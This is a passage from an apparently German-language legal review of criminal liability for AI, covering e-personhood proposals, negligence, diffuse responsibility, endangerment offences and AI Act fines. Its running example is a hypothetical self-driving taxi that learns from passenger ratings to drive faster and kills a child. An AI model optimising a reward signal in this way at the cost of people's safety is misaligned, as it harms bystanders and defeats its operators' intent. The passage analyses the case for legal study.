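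He therefore wants to punish the machine if it has strong AI. Such a machine would pursue goals and understand consequences, which he considers enough for an act. It could also be culpable unless someone had proved that its behaviour was fully determined. Since only a person can be criminally responsible, lawmakers would have to create the e-person, either in the Criminal Code or in a separate code for AI. The e-person would not have the same status as a human being.

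Quarck does not want the status to depend on public opinion alone. He fears the "Eliza effect", named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s whose users credited it with understanding. For him, an e-person must really be able to foresee consequences and weigh them. He leaves it to a future panel from several disciplines to decide when a machine has crossed the threshold to strong AI. He expects strong AI to take some decades, but it already looks likely to arrive sooner.

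Supporters of machine liability usually cite the company as a precedent. Quarck accepts that a sufficiently intelligent robot can commit a crime, but denies that companies can act or be culpable. He keeps only the idea that a company is a "social actor", and adds that corporate criminal liability in Austria has not damaged the rest of criminal law there.

Spilgies thinks the argument fails at several points. Quarck has already defined strong AI as acting intentionally, so his long inquiry into whether it can act has only one possible result. He also relies on changing descriptions of the machine, which is controllable when he dismisses fears of disaster, undetermined when he argues for culpability, and reprogrammable when he praises the preventive effect of punishment. He does not address the objection that punishing a machine relieves the people behind it of responsibility, while the penalty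 still falls largely on them.

Spilgies's main charge is that Quarck confuses two methods by treating intelligence, culpability and personhood sometimes as facts about the machine and sometimes as statuses that society confers. Spilgies considers only one or the other logically defensible, which is probably too strict. A status can depend on a decision and still have factual conditions. Lawmakers confer adulthood at eighteen, for example, because of facts about how people mature. The problem with Quarck's argument is that he does not say which facts would be enough.

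A more serious problem comes at the end of the dissertation, where Quarck concedes that a sanction against AI might not be criminal punishment at all, because the machine would not be an equal member of society and the reproach would weigh less. He suggests a protective measure or a new kind of sanction instead. As Spilgies observes, this removes the basis of the main argument. Lawmakers could introduce a protective measure without finding the machine culpable or making it a person.

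### Rights for the machine's own sake

Hawighorst's study covers the widest range of reasons for creating an e-person. She sorts them into legal culture, moral values and practical usefulness. The moral criteria she examines include the capacity to feel, interests, language, consciousness, reason, free will, life and being human. For each, she asks whether it matters to moral status and then whether it matters to legal status. The second question is necessary because, on the modern understanding she describes, the legislature confers legal personality. A company, for example, has no feelings but is a legal person because that is useful.

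Her e-person is therefore a practical device. She would limit it to autonomous systems that deal with outsiders, and she sees no need on moral grounds for protective rights, such as protection of life or from suffering. She considers punishment separately from contracts, property and liability, with its own questions about action, culpability and purpose.

In her introduction, Hawighorst divides the debate into people who see great opportunities in the e-person and people who fear for humanity's dominant position, and she suspects that the truth lies somewhere in between. She cites pages 15 and 16 of Gaede, presumably his 2019 book, for this division. Neither that citation nor the catalogue record of Gaede's book shows whether he supports an e-person in any of the three senses, what could give a machine rights, how he connects rights with punishability, or what he thinks about human dignity.

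The wider debate concerns both human dignity and the possible dignity of machines. One fear is that machine persons would diminish human beings. Forster and Rieder think that complete equality between humans and AI would not fit a constitution centred on human beings, but they see room for a limited status. Hochmann-Glattmann (2021), in *Autonome technische (Pflege-)Systeme und die Menschenwürde*, a dissertation supervised by Hilgendorf, deals with the more immediate danger that care robots might deceive patients or take decisions away from them. On whether a machine could itself have dignity, Hawighorst draws a comparison with the "dignity of living beings" in the Swiss constitution, which protects animals and plants in the rules on genetic engineering. Swiss law does not make them persons, so recognising a kind of dignity need not mean granting legal personality.

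The possible grounds for rights also have different consequences for punishment. A machine that could suffer but not reason would, like an animal, have a claim to protection but no culpability. A machine that could reason but not feel might fully understand a reproach and have nothing to lose by it. Locke's definition of a person, which Gless quotes, requires both abilities, since a person is "capable of a Law, and Happiness and Misery".

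A machine that met this definition would be a suitable defendant in the traditional sense. It would also have the features people usually cite as reasons to respect one another. Lawmakers could still make it punishable while denying it every right, as Roman law did with slaves, but they would need a better justification than the Romans had for treating slaves this way.

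## Offences and rules for the people who build and use AI

If a court cannot convict Gless's taxi, the prosecutor has to find a person to charge. The charge will almost certainly be negligence, since nobody at the taxi company wanted the child to die. Negligent homicide and negligent injury (section 229 of the Criminal Code) both require proof of several things about a particular person.

### Negligence

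The defendant must have taken less care than a sensible person in the same line of work would have, and such a person must have been able to foresee the harm. The carelessness must have caused a death that proper care could have prevented. The defendant must also have been personally capable of that care and foresight. Almost every one of these requirements is harder to apply when a self-learning system is involved.

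In an established trade, courts can use technical standards, such as ISO and DIN norms, to determine what care is due. In *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme*, Beck pointed out in 2020 that few such standards existed for learning systems, and that the "sensible person" test gives little guidance on complex technology. She is also wary of some existing standards, because they may come from opaque procedures, and of companies' internal guidelines, because they mainly serve the company. In her view, criminal law may enforce only rules that society generally accepts. An internal guideline that let customer ratings influence driving would therefore not protect the taxi's developers.

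Foreseeability is harder because, as Gleß and Weigend explain, a learning machine can surprise its makers in two ways. It may meet a situation for which nobody programmed a suitable response, or it may act on its own experience. An engineer may discover only after a series of accidents that a car misses priority signs in certain light or weather. Beck adds that much depends on how precisely the defendant must foresee the harm. Autonomous cars will certainly injure or kill people at some point, and if foreseeing that is enough, anyone who makes or uses such a car risks prosecution. But if the defendant must foresee the particular chain of events, courts could convict hardly anyone. Beck does not say how much detail is required, though she wants courts to consider how likely, serious and concrete the harm was.

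The taxi case suggests a level in between. Ordinary experience was enough to predict that passengers would reward speed and that a car learning from them would drive faster, even though nobody could have predicted this particular passenger and child.

The requirement that proper care would have prevented the harm comes from a 1957 case. A lorry driver overtook a cyclist with far too little room, and the cyclist fell under the wheels and died. The cyclist was very drunk and would probably have fallen under the lorry even if the driver had kept the proper distance, so the Federal Court of Justice did not hold the driver responsible for the death. In the taxi's case, the prosecutor would have to show that a taxi not trained on ratings would have stopped in time. That may be difficult because even the developer cannot fully reconstruct a driverless car's individual decisions, as Gleß and Weigend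 note. Engineers could perhaps replay the scene with an earlier version of the software, if the company had kept one. If the child stepped out too late for any car to stop, nobody is guilty of negligent homicide, even if using the ratings was reckless.

### Many hands

Beck has her own car case, which involves more people. A programmer at a manufacturer writes software for a self-driving car. A public authority tests the car, its owner buys it, and a taxi driver watches a film while it drives. The sun shines on the tarpaulin of a white lorry standing across the road, and the sensors do not react. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and badly injures a pedestrian. The programmer had never thought this could happen.

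Everyone in this chain contributed something, and each can blame someone else. The same difficulty arose before AI in the leather spray case of 1990, where a company's managers had jointly decided not to recall a spray that was making customers ill. Each could argue that one vote for a recall would have changed nothing, but the Federal Court of Justice still held them liable. Beck accepts that production by many people raises much the same problem for robots as for other goods. She is more concerned that prosecutors usually pick out a few participants, because the evidence against them is better or the case attracts more attention, and that this choice gets little scrutiny.

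For Beck, the new difficulty is that the machine takes part in the decision. A court can attribute harm to a person only if it can regard the harm as that person's work. She doubts that it can do so when a human merely approves what a machine proposes. For example, she cites estimates that people need between 6 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. Her rule of thumb is that the harder it is, psychologically or physically, to go against the machine, the less a court should attribute the result to the human. A user asleep in a fully autonomous car is not driving it, and can be liable only for failing to intervene, and only if the law required them to.

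This rule protects the person most exposed to blame, who is often the last human to touch the controls. But it can also reward bad design. If a company gives its supervisor three seconds to react, the supervisor is more likely to be innocent, and a court should then ask whether the company was careless to design the job that way. Beck thinks programmers or manufacturers may be the right defendants in such cases.

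### Permitted risk and the responsibility gap

Even when prosecutors can trace the harm to someone, that person may have done nothing wrong. Carmakers know that ordinary cars kill people every year, but selling a sound car is a permitted risk. Beck thinks society still has to decide how much risk from autonomous systems it will accept. She would consider how useful a system is, who benefits, how well the people involved can control it, and whether they have done everything possible to reduce the danger. The limit can be based on consent if the only people at risk are those who chose to use the system, but she would permit less risk if it endangers outsiders, such as a child at the roadside.

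The federal ethics commission on automated driving, of which Hilgendorf was a member, took a similar approach in 2017. It accepted unavoidable residual risks if automated driving did less harm overall than human driving. It would allow cars that keep learning while in use only if the learning made them safer. The taxi does not meet this last condition, because what it learned from its passengers made it faster and more dangerous. Its makers could hardly rely on permitted risk, even if their fleet as a whole had fewer accidents than human drivers.

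So the taxi case may not be a responsibility gap. A clearer example would be a car that killed someone in a way nobody could reasonably have anticipated, even though its makers had tested it thoroughly and followed every standard. Scholars disagree about whether such a case needs a remedy. Gleß and Weigend raise the possibility that nobody should be criminally liable, because the public wants the technology and must then accept that it is partly unpredictable. Quarck would punish the machine. Spilgies objects that Quarck never asks how often such cases would arise, although he himself rates the risk of wrong decisions by strong AI as low. Spilgies would consider restorative procedures or technical compliance instead of punishment.

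"Gap" may be the wrong word when everyone took due care, because the rules on negligence are meant to leave no one guilty in that case. The complaint is stronger when somebody was probably careless but the prosecutor cannot prove it.

Ibold argues that machine liability would make matters worse, because makers could claim that they had been entitled to rely on a machine with responsibilities of its own, or that its decision had broken the link between their conduct and the harm. She follows Fateh-Moghadam in judging machine responsibility by the purpose of each field of law. In criminal law, nobody is punished for another's guilt, so convicting the machine would not make it easier to punish its producer.

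Ibold also reports Hilgendorf's suggestion that the law could adopt the fiction that a robot has free will if it is a self-learning system and intervening in its programming no longer makes sense. She replies that developers can take a system offline and retrain it even if it learns while in use. Her reply is convincing for the taxi, whose makers could have removed the ratings at any time, but less so for a program that others have downloaded and altered, because its original developers can no longer recall every copy.

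Beck wants criminal law to keep some role alongside other fields of law. Insurance can compensate the victim and public law can set conditions for the future, but she doubts that either can restore trust in a norm after a serious injury the way a conviction can. She suggests that lawmakers might attach liability to creating a dangerous situation or holding a position of power, as well as to a specific act. She leaves open whether they could do this without damaging the rest of criminal law.

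### An endangerment offence

Some lawyers have a more definite proposal, which is to punish the creation of a danger whether or not it causes harm. Germany already treats drink-driving this way. Under section 316 of the Criminal Code, driving while unfit through alcohol is an offence even on an empty road. Ibold discusses three proposals for products. Hilgendorf would punish anyone who puts an AI product on the market without sufficient safeguards. Lohmann would apply the offence to the marketing of AI systems that Lohmann calls "open", and Georg Freund would apply it to any product that can harm life or health. Freund's model is the law on medicines, which makes it a crime to market a drug if there is good reason to suspect harmful effects.

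Under Hilgendorf's proposal, the people responsible for the taxi might have committed the offence on the day it entered service, six months before the accident. The prosecutor would not need to prove that a differently trained taxi would have stopped for the child. Ibold agrees that an endangerment offence would make convictions more likely for this reason, and she thinks the present law is not enforced enough.

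The common worry that such an offence punishes people without fault applies only to some versions. A driver must still be at least negligent about being unfit to drive, and a manufacturer could likewise be guilty only if it was at least careless in putting the product on the market. Ibold rejects a stricter version that would require neither intent nor negligence. She also sees a conflict with the culpability principle if lawmakers limited the offence to cases in which someone dies or is hurt, without requiring any fault in relation to that harm.

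Whether the offence would deter useful technology depends on how clearly lawmakers define it. Ibold expects that companies would neither make fewer products nor take more care than the law requires. That seems right if they know what the law requires. But "sufficient safeguards" is vague, and a small firm might abandon a care robot because its lawyers could not say what was sufficient. Beck similarly worries that the threat of prosecution for negligence could stop people from researching, making or using autonomous systems whose benefits she takes seriously. A detailed statute would be clearer, but robots change so fast that it could be out of date by the time it took effect.

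Ibold mainly objects that the offence would be hard to reconcile with product safety law. Criminal law may not forbid what a law of equal or higher rank allows, and European law now regulates in detail which AI products may enter the market. Courts would therefore have to read the new offence narrowly, and would end up asking whether the producer had breached duties that already matter for negligence. She acknowledges that Hilgendorf and Lohmann made their proposals before the European Commission published its draft AI Act, so the objection does not count against them.

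The offence would still serve a purpose, because prosecutors would not have to prove that proper care would have saved the victim. Ibold accepts that parliament could constitutionally enact it, but she opposes it on policy grounds. She argues that criminal law should be the last resort, and she does not think the risks of AI products are inherently greater than those of other technical products or different in kind. Her view of the risks is easier to accept for a diagnostic program than for today's AI agents, which were barely in use when she was writing.

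### Fines for breaking the rules

A regulatory offence is less drastic. The authorities need only show that someone broke a rule on building, selling or using a technology, not that this caused harm, and the usual sanction is a fine. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies on such fines. A company that uses a prohibited AI practice faces up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 per cent. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

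Ibold, who worked with the December 2023 draft, sees these fines as a special form of product responsibility. They apply only to breaches of duties in the Act, so they avoid the conflict that concerns her in a general endangerment offence. She expected German lawmakers to make such breaches at least regulatory offences, and possibly crimes too.

She also identifies a weakness in how the fines apply to companies. European competition law allows authorities to fine a company for a breach by anyone who acted for it, without identifying the individual. Many German lawyers read the EU's data protection rules in the same way. The European Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023 that authorities need not identify a responsible individual under those rules, though the breach must be intentional or negligent. The AI Act has no such model and leaves the matter to national law. German authorities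 must therefore show that a senior person committed the breach or failed to supervise those who did, and an attempt to introduce a broader law on corporate sanctions failed. The need to show a senior person's responsibility brings back the problem of many hands, which the AI Act could have avoided.

The Act would also have little effect on Gless's taxi. Cars are largely covered by separate rules on vehicle approval, so most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply to them directly. In Germany, a 2021 statute on autonomous driving requires a human technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off. The child's family would probably learn more from an investigation under that statute than from one under the AI Act.

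### Regulation before a product is in use

In the subtitle of his book, Gaede calls for regulating AI "beyond its mere application", but the subtitle does not specify the stage, the danger, the regulating body or the sanctions he has in mind. Beck cites the book once in her 2020 article, referring to page 65 on the punishment of machines, not on regulation. Ibold discusses three authors' proposals for an endangerment offence, but Gaede is not among them.

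The other authors differ on how early the law should intervene. Negligence law usually becomes relevant only after someone is hurt, although a court may then examine decisions made during development. The offences that Hilgendorf, Lohmann and Freund propose would apply from the time a product reaches the market. Beck would have the law intervene earlier. She suggests that public law should set conditions for developing new technologies as well as for using them, but she does not propose criminal penalties for breaking those conditions.

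The AI Act also mostly applies only once a product reaches the market. It exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and it generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a product is sold or put into service. A company can therefore build and test a system in its own laboratory largely outside the Act. The exemption for work before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as on a public road.

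The largest general-purpose models are a partial exception. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of computation in training, which can be before training is finished. The Commission can itself fine these providers up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover. These rules begin to regulate the creation of AI, whatever its later use, but an administrative authority enforces them and the Act itself contains no criminal penalties.
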